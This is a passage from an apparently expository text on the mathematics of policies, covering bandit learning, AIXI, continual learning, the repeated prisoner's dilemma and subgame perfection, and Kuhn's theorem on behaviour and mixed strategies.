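| No plays yet | 1/2 |
| (1, W) | 2/3 |
| (1, L) | 1/3 |
| (1, W, 1, W) | 3/4 |
| (1, W, 1, L) | 1/2 |
| (1, W, 2, W) | 1/2 |
| (1, W, 2, L) | 5/6 |

### Changing conduct, fixed policy

The gambler may choose by coin toss in the first round and strongly prefer machine 1 by the third. Her behaviour has changed, but every line of the table was fixed before she started playing. Her policy is a single function of the history, and playing only adds to that history.

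Someone could write the whole function in advance on a card like the porter's, which would need 349,525 lines for ten rounds. A clerk who followed the card, using a source of random numbers, would appear to learn as well as she does, even though the card would never change.

Her probabilities depend only on the numbers of wins and losses on each machine, not on the order of the results, so these four counts can replace the full history. Before the tenth round there are 262,144 possible histories but only 220 combinations of the counts. If we include the counts in the state, her policy is Markov and stationary.

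Thompson sampling also always gives each machine a positive probability of being chosen, because each Beta distribution covers every rate between 0 and 1, so the policy rules out no history. If both machines in a pair sometimes pay and sometimes don't, an observer who knew her trajectory distribution for that pair could work out how she would play on any other pair.

### What a memoryless choice loses

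Suppose the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, but the gambler doesn't know which machine has which. If she ignores her results and plays machine 1 with a fixed probability p, then each time she plays the worse machine she wins, on average, 0.2 fewer coins than she would have on the better one.

- If machine 1 is better, she loses 0.2 · (1 − p) per round on average.
- If machine 2 is better, she loses 0.2 · p per round on average.

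These losses add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. Tossing a fair coin makes both losses exactly 0.1. Changing p from round to round on a timetable doesn't help, since over n rounds the two total losses still add up to 0.2n. Every Markov policy on the single state therefore loses at least 100 coins per 1,000 rounds in one of the two orders.

This is consistent with Derman and Strauch's theorem, because a policy's Markov counterpart depends on the environment. Thompson sampling has one counterpart when machine 1 is better and another when machine 2 is better, and the gambler doesn't know which to use.

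With memory, she can do far better. As with the porter's signs, each result multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor, here 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She only needs to track the lead, which is the number of results in favour of machine 1 (wins on it and losses on machine 2) minus the number in favour of machine 2. She plays machine 1 when the lead is positive, plays machine 2 when it is negative, and tosses a coin when it is zero.

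If machine 1 is better, the lead rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4, whichever machine she plays. By the standard formulas for random walks, an endless series of rounds includes on average five with the lead at zero and ten with the lead below zero. She plays the worse machine in half of the rounds at zero and all of the rounds below zero, or 12.5 rounds on average. Her expected total loss is therefore 12.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 coins. A gambler who chooses a machine by coin toss every round loses that much, on average, in 25 rounds.

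### Losses that grow like a logarithm

The problem is harder when the rates could be anything. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, study history-dependent policies, in which each choice depends on the earlier choices and payouts. They measure loss by "regret", the expected reward from always playing the best machine minus the expected reward under the policy. With two machines, regret equals the difference between the rates multiplied by the expected number of plays on the worse machine.

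Lai and Robbins construct policies whose regret after n rounds is close to

(θ* − θ) / I(θ, θ*) · ln n,

where θ* is the better rate, θ is the worse one, and

I(θ, θ*) = θ · ln(θ/θ*) + (1 − θ) · ln((1 − θ)/(1 − θ*)).

The quantity I measures how much evidence a play on the worse machine gives, on average, against the hypothesis that its rate is θ*. For rates of 0.4 and 0.6, I is 0.2 · ln 1.5, or about 0.081, and the regret is close to ln n / ln 1.5.

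| Rounds | Least loss without memory, in the worse order | Lai and Robbins's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 coins | 17 coins |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 coins | 34 coins |

The formula describes the limit for large n, so the actual regret after 1,000 rounds may differ noticeably from 17.

Their policy defines the "leader" as the machine with the best average among those that have had at least a certain share of the plays. With two machines, the gambler considers machine 1 in odd rounds and machine 2 in even rounds. She calculates an upper confidence bound for that machine, roughly the highest rate still compatible with its results. If this bound is at least as high as the leader's average, she plays the machine she is considering. Otherwise she plays the leader. A machine's bound rises slowly while it isn't played, so she occasionally tries even a machine with poor results again.

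These occasional trials are unavoidable. Suppose a policy plays the 0.4 machine only m times in n rounds. A machine with a rate slightly above 0.6 would produce similar results with probability about e^(−mI), and the policy would then rarely play the better machine and lose an amount proportional to n. To keep this risk small enough, m must grow roughly like ln n / I. Lai and Robbins prove that their formula is the lowest regret possible in the limit for any policy whose regret, whatever the rates, grows more slowly than every positive power of n. This condition is needed to exclude a gambler who always plays machine 1, because she loses nothing when machine 1 is better. The proof also assumes that rates slightly above the better one are possible. That assumption fails when the gambler knows the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, which is why her loss could stop at 2.5 coins.

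Thompson sampling also achieves this limit, a result that *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) credits to Agrawal and Goyal. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) instead bounds Thompson sampling's regret with K machines over T rounds to the order of √(KT ln T). This bound grows faster than a logarithm because it covers every set of rates at once, including rates too close together to distinguish in T rounds.

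A policy can use its whole history and still learn badly. Suppose a greedy gambler always plays the machine with the higher estimated rate, where her estimate after w wins and l losses on a machine is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). If she starts on the 0.6 machine and loses the first round, her estimate for it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so she moves to the other one. Her estimate for the 0.4 machine then tends towards 0.4, and if it never drops to 1/3, she never goes back. When a coin toss decides where she starts, this happens in about 3.5 per cent of runs, and it costs her an average of 0.2 coins per round for ever.

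Russo and colleagues compare the two approaches in an example with three machines. The first has paid 600 times in 1,000 plays, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy player chooses the first and will probably never try the third again. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It therefore keeps trying the third machine, which might still prove to be the best, and almost never plays the second, which 1,000 plays have shown to be worse than the first.

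### AIXI: learning in any computable environment

Thompson's gambler assumes that each machine pays out at a constant rate. A more general learner would also consider machines that pay on alternate plays, or only after a certain sequence of choices. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an idealised agent called AIXI, which considers as a possible environment every computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards.

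A program q of length ℓ(q) bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. A program is consistent with a history if it produces the history's observations when given its actions. AIXI discards programs as soon as they become inconsistent with its experience. The programs are deterministic, but Hutter notes that a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

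We include the reward r(o) in each observation o. Let ξ(o | h, a) be the total weight of the programs that are consistent with h and respond to action a with o, divided by the total weight of those consistent with h. (For simplicity, we assume that every program keeps producing output.) The value of an action after history h is then

Q(h, a) = Σ_o ξ(o | h, a) · [r(o) + V(h, a, o)],

and the value of the history is V(h) = max_a Q(h, a), with V equal to zero after the last decision. AIXI's decision rule is to choose an action with the highest Q(h_t, a). Hutter's own formula fits on one line because he substitutes the definition of V into itself until only alternating maximums and sums remain. Leike uses a version with discounted rewards that can also go on for ever.

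A miniature version with only three programs and two rounds shows how the calculation works. Exactly one machine pays in each round.

| Program | Length | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 always pays | 3 digits | 4/7 |
| Machine 2 always pays | 4 digits | 2/7 |
| Machine 1 pays in the first round, machine 2 in the second | 5 digits | 1/7 |

If the agent starts with machine 1, it wins with probability 5/7. The first and third programs then remain, so playing machine 1 again wins with probability 4/5. If the agent loses the first play, only the second program remains and machine 2 is certain to pay. The value of starting with machine 1 is therefore 5/7 × (1 + 4/5) + 2/7 × 1 = 11/7. The same calculation for machine 2 gives 2/7 × (1 + 1) + 5/7 × 4/5 = 8/7, so the agent starts with machine 1. It plays machine 1 again after a win and switches to machine 2 after a loss.

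AIXI learns in the same sense as the gambler, since its actions depend on its experience although its formula never changes. No program can compute the formula exactly. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", which means that a program could keep revising its guess at each action and eventually settle on the right one, though we couldn't tell when it had. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although approximations within any fixed margin of the best value are. Practical programs use much cruder approximations. Hutter reports that one learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules.

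Hutter and Leike also differ on how good AIXI is. Hutter argues that it is the most intelligent agent possible, partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike shows that every policy has this property when the class of environments includes all computable ones, because wherever two policies first differ, some computable environment rewards one and punishes the other.

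Leike also proves that an unlucky choice of starting weights can make AIXI behave very badly. Suppose machine 1 pays a little, and a very short program, which therefore has a large weight, predicts that playing machine 2 would stop all payouts forever. AIXI might never try machine 2, so nothing in its history would contradict the program. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and Hutter allows any reasonable language. Thompson sampling extends to general environments if the agent draws a whole environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Leike proves that the value of this policy converges to the best possible value. In environments where agents can recover from their mistakes, its average regret per step also falls to zero.

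### Why AIXI needs its whole history

Hutter's AIXI stores its entire history. Four counts were enough for the gambler only because she assumed that the order of the results didn't matter, whereas AIXI also considers environments in which the order matters.

Consider an environment that shows the agent n digits, each 0 or 1, then names one position and rewards the agent for giving the digit that was there. There are 2^n possible series of digits, so a summary with fewer than 2^n values must be the same for two of them. If those two differ at the named position, the agent can't be certain of answering correctly in both cases. Since n can be any number, no summary that loses information about the digits is good enough for every environment. The agent could still compress its history if it could recover all of it.

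This argument concerns the whole class of environments, whereas AIXI's policy depends on one weighted mixture of them. To see whether this policy also needs the whole history, suppose that two histories differ in one early observation and that the same long series of memory tests follows both. Each test asks about digits from the series itself, and the environment always rewards correct answers. By the end of the series, simple programs that reward accurate recall should hold most of the remaining weight. If the next question is about the early observation, AIXI should answer differently after the two histories, so they can't lead to the same memory state.

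This is a reason to expect that AIXI can't discard any part of its history, but not a proof. The agent's lifetime might be too short for such a series, and a proof would also need to show that rival programs had lost enough weight. A belief state would be no more compact, since it would have to include a weight for each of infinitely many programs.

### Learning as switching among base agents

People often say that a learner "changes its policy", which seems to contradict the idea that a policy is fixed. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to make sense of this. They start with a "basis", which can be any set of policies, and call its members base agents. A "learning rule" σ selects one base agent for each history. The basis generates a policy π if, for some learning rule,

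π(a | h) = σ(h)(a | h)

for every action a and every history h that π can reach in the given environment.

A natural basis for Thompson's gambler is the set of fixed mixtures, each of which plays machine 1 with a constant probability p. At first she acts like the mixture with p = 1/2. If she wins on machine 1, she acts like the mixture with p = 2/3, and if she then loses on machine 2, she acts like the one with p = 5/6. Each base agent is memoryless, so everything she has learned is reflected in which one she acts like.

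Abel and colleagues prove that every policy has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it. They number the reachable histories and construct two base agents. One agrees with the policy on the odd-numbered histories and differs on the even-numbered ones, while the other does the reverse. At each history, the learning rule selects the agent that agrees with the policy. Using three or more base agents in rotation produces further bases.

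The theorem holds for every policy because it places so few restrictions on the basis. For example, a stubborn gambler always plays machine 1, whatever happens. One base agent plays machine 1 in odd rounds and machine 2 in even rounds, and another does the opposite. If we switch between them every round, we get the stubborn gambler. Abel and colleagues define a "continual learning agent" as one that the basis generates and that never reaches a point after which it always matches a single base agent. The stubborn gambler is a continual learning agent relative to this basis, although payouts never influence her choices. But the gambler who uses Thompson sampling is not one relative to a basis that contains Thompson sampling, because she matches that base agent from the start.

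Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on the basis, but give two reasons why it is still meaningful. First, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning must refer to some arbitrary standard. Second, they point out that engineers don't choose a basis freely. If a program uses a neural network of a certain size, the possible settings of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) form an obvious basis, and the training method is the learning rule. The second reason is more convincing, but it relies on facts about how people build the agent, and the agent's policy doesn't include those facts.

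With a sensible basis, the distinction between agents that stop and agents that continue has practical consequences. Abel and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid with ten hidden versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At each step there was a probability of 0.001 that the version would change, and the agent couldn't see which version was active. Two agents used Q-learning, a method that maintains an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. Both chose a random action 15 per cent of the time. One always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until its estimates stopped changing. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept adjusting earned more on average, as Abel and colleagues expected. (The switching grid is a fixed function of the history too, because the history and the latest action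 always determine the probabilities of the next observation.)

### In what sense a learner changes its policy

If "policy" means the function on all histories, learning never changes it. This is true of both the stubborn gambler and Thompson's gambler, so it doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

If "policy" means a base agent, a policy can change, but that claim is incomplete until we know the basis. Suppose engineers train a neural network to take the record of play as input and return Thompson's probabilities, and then fix its weights. Its choices would continue to improve as the record grew. Researchers call this "in-context learning", and Abel and colleagues hope to connect it to their definition. The network would have stopped learning relative to the possible settings of its weights, but it would go on learning for ever relative to the fixed mixtures. Two people using different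 bases could therefore disagree about whether the network was still learning while agreeing on everything it did.

We can also describe the change without choosing a basis. After history h, only the policy's continuation still matters, which is the function π_h(a | k) = π(a | hk) for every further sequence k. Thompson's gambler starts with a continuation that plays machine 1 with probability 1/2 in the next round. After (1, W, 2, L), her continuation plays it with probability 5/6.

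But the continuation also changes for a gambler who alternates between the machines and ignores every payout. We can distinguish learning from following a fixed schedule by comparing histories with the same actions but different observations. The alternating gambler has the same continuation after (1, W) and (1, L), while Thompson's gambler has different ones.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, use a numerical measure of this kind called "plasticity", which Abel and others proposed in 2025. An agent's plasticity is the most information that its observations in one period can carry about its actions in another, across a given set of environments. For the first payout and the second choice, with machines of any payout rates, the alternating gambler's plasticity is zero. Thompson's gambler repeats her first choice with probability 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss, so her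 plasticity is about 0.082 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

An agent can respond strongly to its observations without learning anything useful. One gambler stays with a machine when it pays and leaves when it doesn't, and another does the opposite. For both, the first result completely determines the second choice, so their plasticity is one bit. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the first gambler loses 0.08 coins per round in the long run and the second loses 0.12, which is worse than choosing at random. Thompson's gambler responds much more weakly to her first result, but her average loss per round falls towards zero.

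## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: rules for situations that never arise

A slot machine pays at the same rate however often the gambler has played it, but another person can respond to what we did before. When they do, a policy's rules for situations that never arise can determine whether it is sensible to follow its other rules.

Suppose a baker and a cheesemaker exchange sealed boxes every Friday. Each can cooperate (C) by sending good produce or defect (D) by sending scraps. The table gives the baker's payoff first.

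| | Cheesemaker cooperates | Cheesemaker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Baker cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Baker defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better that week by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The lecture notes *Repeated games* explain that two people who play only once will both defect, but that cooperation may become possible if they keep meeting.

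After each round, the two players play another with probability δ. Round t therefore takes place with probability δ^(t-1), and a player who earns 3 in every round expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. If δ is 0.9, the players play ten rounds on average and the expected total is 30.

### Three policies with the same run

Each player's observation o_t is the other's move in the previous round, and o_1 is blank. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, use "strategy" for what we have called a deterministic history-dependent policy. Three well-known examples are:

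- **Always cooperate:** d_t(C | h_t) = 1 after every history.
- **Tit for tat:** d_1(C | h_1) = 1. From the second round on, d_t(C | h_t) is 1 if o_t was C and 0 if it was D.
- **Permanent punishment,** also known as "grim trigger": d_t(C | h_t) is 1 if h_t contains no defection by either player, and 0 otherwise.

Any two players who use these policies, whether the same one or different ones, cooperate in every round, so the run doesn't show which policies they have. A difference appears only if someone defects. Suppose the baker sends scraps by accident in the second week, and both players otherwise follow the same policy. In each pair of letters below, the baker's move comes first.

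| Policy of both players | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit for tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Permanent punishment | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD |

Under tit for tat, the cheesemaker responds to the baker's scraps by sending scraps in week 3, just as the baker returns to good produce. The baker then sends scraps in response, and they take turns sending scraps for as long as the exchanges last.

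Over three weeks, each player has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories. If both players cooperate throughout, we see the policy's action after only three of them. Another four could occur if the other player defected. The remaining 14 contain a move of the player's own that the policy rules out, so no opponent could cause them, and we cannot learn from the player's behaviour what the policy prescribes there. That move is usually a defection, but under tit for tat and permanent punishment it can also be cooperation just after the other player has defected.

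### Reciprocity requires a record

Nothing about the exchange changes from week to week, so a player can react only to past moves. If the cheesemaker's policy depends only on the unchanging game and the date, it just sets a probability of cooperating for each Friday. The baker's move this Friday then has no effect on the cheesemaker's later moves, and she does best to defect every time. When both players are restricted to such policies, the only equilibrium is for both to defect forever. With δ at 0.9, each expects 10 points instead of 30.

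This doesn't contradict Derman and Strauch's theorem that a Markov policy can match the expected reward of any history-dependent one, because their theorem takes the environment as given. Against a cheesemaker who plays tit for tat, the Markov counterpart of the baker's tit for tat is to cooperate every week, and it earns her the same 3 points a week. But if she adopted it, the cheesemaker could take 5 points every week without consequences.

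*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only two steps. First, agent A can help agent B, in which case A loses 0.1 points and B gains 1. The game then moves at random to one of two states, which are worth 0 and 10 points to B whatever either agent does. Finally, B can give A 9 points without losing any itself.

If B gives the 9 points only when A has helped, A's best choice is to help, and the expected totals are 8.9 for A and 6 for B. If B's policy is Markov, its gift can depend on the random state but not on whether A helped. A then loses 0.1 points by helping and gains nothing, so it never helps in equilibrium. Lu and colleagues enumerated the deterministic equilibria. B's expected total was 5 in every Markov equilibrium, but history-dependent policies added two outcomes in which it was 6.

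Reciprocity is easy in the example because B loses nothing by repaying A. If B had to give up any points to repay A, B would keep them at the last step, and A would have no reason to help. The baker and the cheesemaker do give something up when they reciprocate, and they can do so only because they never know that an exchange is the last.

Lu and colleagues also trained two Q-learning agents that took turns over 20 steps. On its turn, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 100. The agents saw the time and whose turn it was, but not what had happened before, and after training neither ever helped. In a second version, each agent also had a balance of artificial money and could offer one unit of it in return for help. Both then helped on all ten of their turns and earned a reward of 990 each. The balances are a compact record of past conduct, but the second version also required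 an agent that accepted payment to help, so enforcement may explain as much of the difference as memory does.

### What unreached rules do to the reached ones

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by changing policy while the other keeps theirs. The three policies above lead to the same run when both players use them, but they don't all make cooperation rational.

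If the cheesemaker always cooperates, the baker earns 5 a round by defecting, so mutual unconditional cooperation isn't an equilibrium for any δ.

If the cheesemaker uses permanent punishment, the baker can defect once for 5, but after that she gets at most 1 a round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.9, she expects 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting.

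Tit for tat punishes less, so cooperation requires a higher δ. Its next move depends only on the baker's last one, so she faces an environment with two states, and one of three stationary policies is best for her. Cooperating throughout gives 3/(1 − δ), and defecting throughout gives 5 + δ/(1 − δ), as before. Defecting one week and cooperating the next earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperating throughout is at least as good as alternating when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3, so mutual tit for tat is an equilibrium only when δ is at least 2/3.

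These thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a course handout, derives a threshold of 1/2 for both policies, consistent with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

If δ is 0.6, two players who use permanent punishment have no reason to change strategy, while two who use tit for tat do, even though both pairs have taken the same actions so far. The pairs differ only in how each player would respond to a defection that hasn't happened.

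### Equilibrium after every history

Nash equilibrium constrains a policy's rules for unreached situations only through their effect on the other player, so an equilibrium can include rules that a player wouldn't want to follow if those situations arose. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets 2. If it enters, each gets 1 when the monopolist accepts the competition, while a price war gives the firm −1 and the monopolist 0. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, since the monopolist never has to fight. But if the firm did enter, the monopolist would get 0 by fighting and 1 by accepting the competition.

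A pair of policies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is an equilibrium after every history, including those that the policies rule out. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this stronger requirement, which excludes the monopolist's threat. *Repeated games Lecture 10* (2005) gives a simple test that works even in a game with infinitely many histories. The pair passes if no player can gain, after any history, by changing one action and then returning to the policy.

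Permanent punishment passes this test when δ is at least 1/2. After a history without defections, the calculation above applies. After any other history, both players defect for ever whatever happens, so a player who cooperated once would earn 0 instead of 1 in that round and would not change later play.

The policy fails if it is changed slightly so that each player punishes only the other's defections. If the baker has just sent scraps in return for good produce, the cheesemaker will now defect for ever. The baker has not yet seen the cheesemaker defect, so under her rule she cooperates this week and gets 0, when she could get 1 by defecting. *Repeated games Lecture 10* makes this point and repairs the policy by prescribing defection after a defection by either player.

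The two versions differ only after histories in which the player has defected and the other has not. Neither version can produce such a history, so they have the same trajectory distribution against every opponent. Yet only one of them satisfies subgame perfection.

### Why tit for tat fails

Tit for tat depends only on the last round, so the test requires four comparisons. The table shows what the baker expects if she follows the policy, and if she departs from it once and then returns.

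| Last round (own move first) | Tit for tat prescribes | Total from following it | Total from departing once | Worth following when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, or no round yet | C | 3/(1 − δ) | 5/(1 − δ²) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| CD | D | 5/(1 − δ²) | 3/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| DC | C | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | 1/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| DD | D | 1/(1 − δ) | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

No value of δ satisfies all four conditions, so mutual tit for tat is never subgame perfect with these payoffs. The first and last conditions already conflict, because players patient enough to cooperate at the start are too patient to keep defecting after a mutual defection. With δ at 0.9, following tit for tat after a mutual defection gives the baker 10 points. If she sends good produce once instead, she gets 0 that week, but the cheesemaker responds with good produce the next week, and her expected total is about 23.7.

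Kalai and colleagues show that tit for tat can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium with other payoffs, but only by coincidence. If both players' 0 in the baker's table were −1, all four comparisons would be ties at δ = 1/2. Any sequence of moves would then be a best response to tit for tat, including the sequence that tit for tat prescribes. Any change in δ, however small, would break the ties, and tit for tat would no longer be subgame perfect.

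Their general result concerns "reactive" strategies, which depend on the other player's past moves and ignore the player's own. If the cheesemaker's strategy is reactive, he plays the same way from then on after any two histories in which the baker made the same moves. The baker must therefore expect the same total after both, since otherwise she could gain after one by playing as she would after the other. This forces the first two rows of the table to be ties, and the last two as well. Kalai and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium survives small changes in δ only if both players defect in every round. The flawed version of permanent punishment is also reactive. A cooperative policy that is subgame perfect over a range of δ has to take account of the player's own lapses, although it never produces any.

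Subgame perfection isn't especially restrictive in other respects. *Repeated games Lecture 10* states a standard "folk theorem" for this game, according to which, for any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium achieves it if δ is high enough.

### Rubinstein's puzzle

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that game theorists don't use the concept of a strategy the way textbooks usually introduce it, as a player's complete plan of action, and that this mismatch often causes confusion. A plan only has to cover whatever other people or chance might do, but a strategy also specifies what the player will do after abandoning it.

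*Sequential Games* illustrates the puzzle with a small game. A referee puts a dollar on the table, and player 1 can take it or leave it. Taking the money ends the game. If a player leaves one, two or three dollars, the referee adds another dollar and the other player has the same choice. If player 2 leaves four dollars, player 1 gets them.

Player 1 has four strategies, because she has two possible actions at one dollar and two at three dollars. In two of these strategies she takes the first dollar, and they differ only in what she would do at three dollars. They seem identical as plans, since a player who takes the first dollar never faces the second choice.

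But player 1's second choice matters to player 2. Working backwards from the last choice, we find that player 2 would take four dollars, so player 1 would take three, so player 2 would take two, and so player 1 takes the first dollar. If player 2 expected player 1 to leave the three dollars, he would leave the two and wait for four. To explain what player 2 would do, we therefore have to specify player 1's second choice, which player 1's own plan leaves out.

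### Other players' beliefs

Rubinstein suggests interpreting such an entry as what the other players believe. "Player 1 would take the three dollars" describes what player 2 expects if player 1 unexpectedly leaves the first dollar. If player 1 intends to leave that dollar, the entry also describes player 1's plan, which matches player 2's expectation in equilibrium, but otherwise it describes only the expectation.

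This solves the puzzle but changes what a strategy is. We can no longer say that a player chooses a strategy, because nobody chooses other people's beliefs. In a game with three or more players, a single entry also implies that all the other players have the same belief about what someone would do after an unexpected move. And if a theorist allows only policies that need little memory, this limits the players' expectations of one another as well as their plans.

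It also makes subgame perfection harder to accept. Suppose the referee has a hundred dollars, and each player has left money on the table twenty times. Subgame perfection requires each to keep expecting the other to take the money at the next opportunity. A reasonable person would probably have stopped expecting that by then.

### Provision for mistakes

A second interpretation still treats the entries as part of the player's own plan, because people make mistakes. A baker who intends to send good produce may pick up the wrong box and need to know what to do next.

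If each intended move has a small probability of turning into its opposite, every history can occur and every entry affects the players' rewards. Over a very long series of rounds, two players who always cooperate still average almost 3 points a round. Two who use permanent punishment average little more than 1, because an early slip sets off the punishment. Slips move two tit-for-tat players between steady cooperation, taking turns to defect, and steady defection. All four combinations of moves occur equally often in the long run, so their average is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however rare the slips are. Without slips, all three pairs would average 3.

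This interpretation works well when departures really are accidents, but it is less convincing when there have been many departures. If one move in a hundred is a slip, the chance of twenty slips in twenty moves is 1 in 10^40, so some other explanation is surely more likely.

Even one departure may look deliberate. In another game from *Sequential Games*, Ann can stay at home, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or go out. If she goes out, they choose separately between two concerts. Meeting at her favourite gives her 3 and Bob 1, meeting at his gives her 1 and Bob 3, and missing each other gives both 0.

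In one subgame perfect equilibrium, Ann stays at home, and if she did go out, both would choose Bob's favourite. Bob can still expect this after she goes out if he regards her move as a slip. But if he assumes that she meant it, he should notice that only her own favourite could give her more than the payoff of 2 she gave up. He should then go there too, and Ann, foreseeing this, should go out. The rules for what follows her move therefore depend on how Bob explains it, and so does whether she should go out at all.

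### Leaving the entries out

The simplest response to the puzzle is to drop the entries for histories that the player's own choices rule out. This leaves a reduced strategy, or plan of action, like the gardener's. In the four-dollar game, player 1 has three reduced strategies: take the first dollar, leave it and take the three dollars later, or leave the money both times.

*Sequential Games* avoids calling reduced strategies "plans of action", because a sensible way of planning can produce a full strategy. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will go to her favourite concert with probability q. She first works out which concert she would choose if she went out. Her favourite gives her 3q on average and Bob's gives 1 − q, so she would choose hers if q is above 1/4. She then compares 3q with the 2 she gets at home, and goes out only if q is above 2/3. If q is 1/2, she stays at home, but she has already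 worked out that she would have chosen her favourite concert.

The textbook acknowledges that she could have planned differently. With q at 1/2, neither concert gives her more than 1.5 on average, so she can see, without choosing between them, that going out isn't worthwhile. Working backwards shows how a player's own reasoning can produce such an entry. This partly answers Rubinstein, but it doesn't show that the player has any use for the entry once she has decided.

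Reduced strategies are enough to find Nash equilibria, but not to test for subgame perfection, which depends on the entries they omit. For example, the two versions of permanent punishment have the same reduced strategy. Someone who knows only that strategy can predict how the baker will respond to every sequence of boxes from the cheesemaker, but not whether she would send good produce the Friday after sending scraps herself.

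## The absent-minded driver: policies for agents that forget

The baker can respond to a box of scraps only if she remembers receiving it. An agent with a poor memory can still follow a policy, but its rules must respond identically to any histories it can't tell apart. For such an agent, it can matter when it makes its random choices. The best policy at the start may also look like a mistake to the agent halfway through.

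### Drawing a plan or drawing each action

A player with a mixed strategy draws a whole deterministic policy before play starts, while a player with a behaviour strategy draws each action separately, as the rules d_t(a | h_t) require. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, study when the two are equivalent. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call these strategies "mixed policies" and "behavioural policies".

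Suppose a jeweller hides a ring each morning in the attic or the cellar. In the evening she visits one of the two, usually to fetch the ring but sometimes as a decoy, in case a thief is watching. A deterministic policy for one day specifies where to hide the ring, where to go if it is in the attic, and where to go if it is in the cellar. There are eight such policies, and her mixed strategy randomises over three of them.

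| Hide the ring in | Visit, if it is in the attic | Visit, if it is in the cellar | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | Attic | Attic | 1/2 |
| Attic | Cellar | Cellar | 1/4 |
| Cellar | Cellar | Cellar | 1/4 |

We can convert this into a behaviour strategy. Say that a plan fits a history if it chooses every action of the player's own that the history contains. Then

d(a | h) = (weight of the plans that fit h and choose a after it) / (weight of all plans that fit h).

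If no plan with positive weight fits h, any probabilities will do.

All the plans are consistent with the history in the morning, so she hides the ring in the attic with probability 3/4. If the ring is in the attic, the consistent plans have total weight 3/4, and the one under which she visits the attic has weight 1/2, so she visits the attic with probability 2/3. If the ring is in the cellar, only the last plan is consistent, and she visits the cellar for certain. Under the top plan she would visit the attic, but that plan is excluded here because a jeweller who had drawn it would never have hidden the ring in the cellar.

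Under the new rules, the probability that she hides the ring in the attic and visits the attic is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The probability that she hides it in the attic and visits the cellar is 1/4, and the probability that she uses the cellar both times is also 1/4. The mixed strategy gives the same three probabilities.

### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

Kuhn proved in 1953 that this conversion works for every player with perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define the player's experience at a position as the sequence of information sets she has met and actions she has taken. She has perfect recall if her experience is the same at every position within each information set. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, separate perfect recall into remembering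 what she knew and remembering what she did.

Two strategies are equivalent if the probability of reaching any given position is the same under both, whatever the other players and chance do. Kuhn's theorem states that under perfect recall every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, and vice versa.

The proof of the first half multiplies the converted probabilities along a run. A plan fits the next history exactly when it fitted the previous one and chose the action taken there, because an observation never eliminates a plan. Each numerator therefore equals the next denominator. These cancel, leaving the weight of the plans that fit the whole run, which is the probability that the player draws such a plan.

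This proof uses perfect recall at one step. A behaviour strategy has a single rule for each information set, so the formula must give the same answer at every position in the set. With perfect recall it does, because the player's record is the same at every position, so the same plans fit it.

To convert a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy, the player can toss all her coins in advance and write down the results. The weight of a plan is then the product of the probabilities of its entries. The jeweller's behaviour strategy gives weight 3/4 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/2 to hiding the ring in the attic and then visiting wherever it is. Her original mixed strategy gave that plan no weight, but the two mixed strategies are equivalent because they differ only in entries that she never uses.

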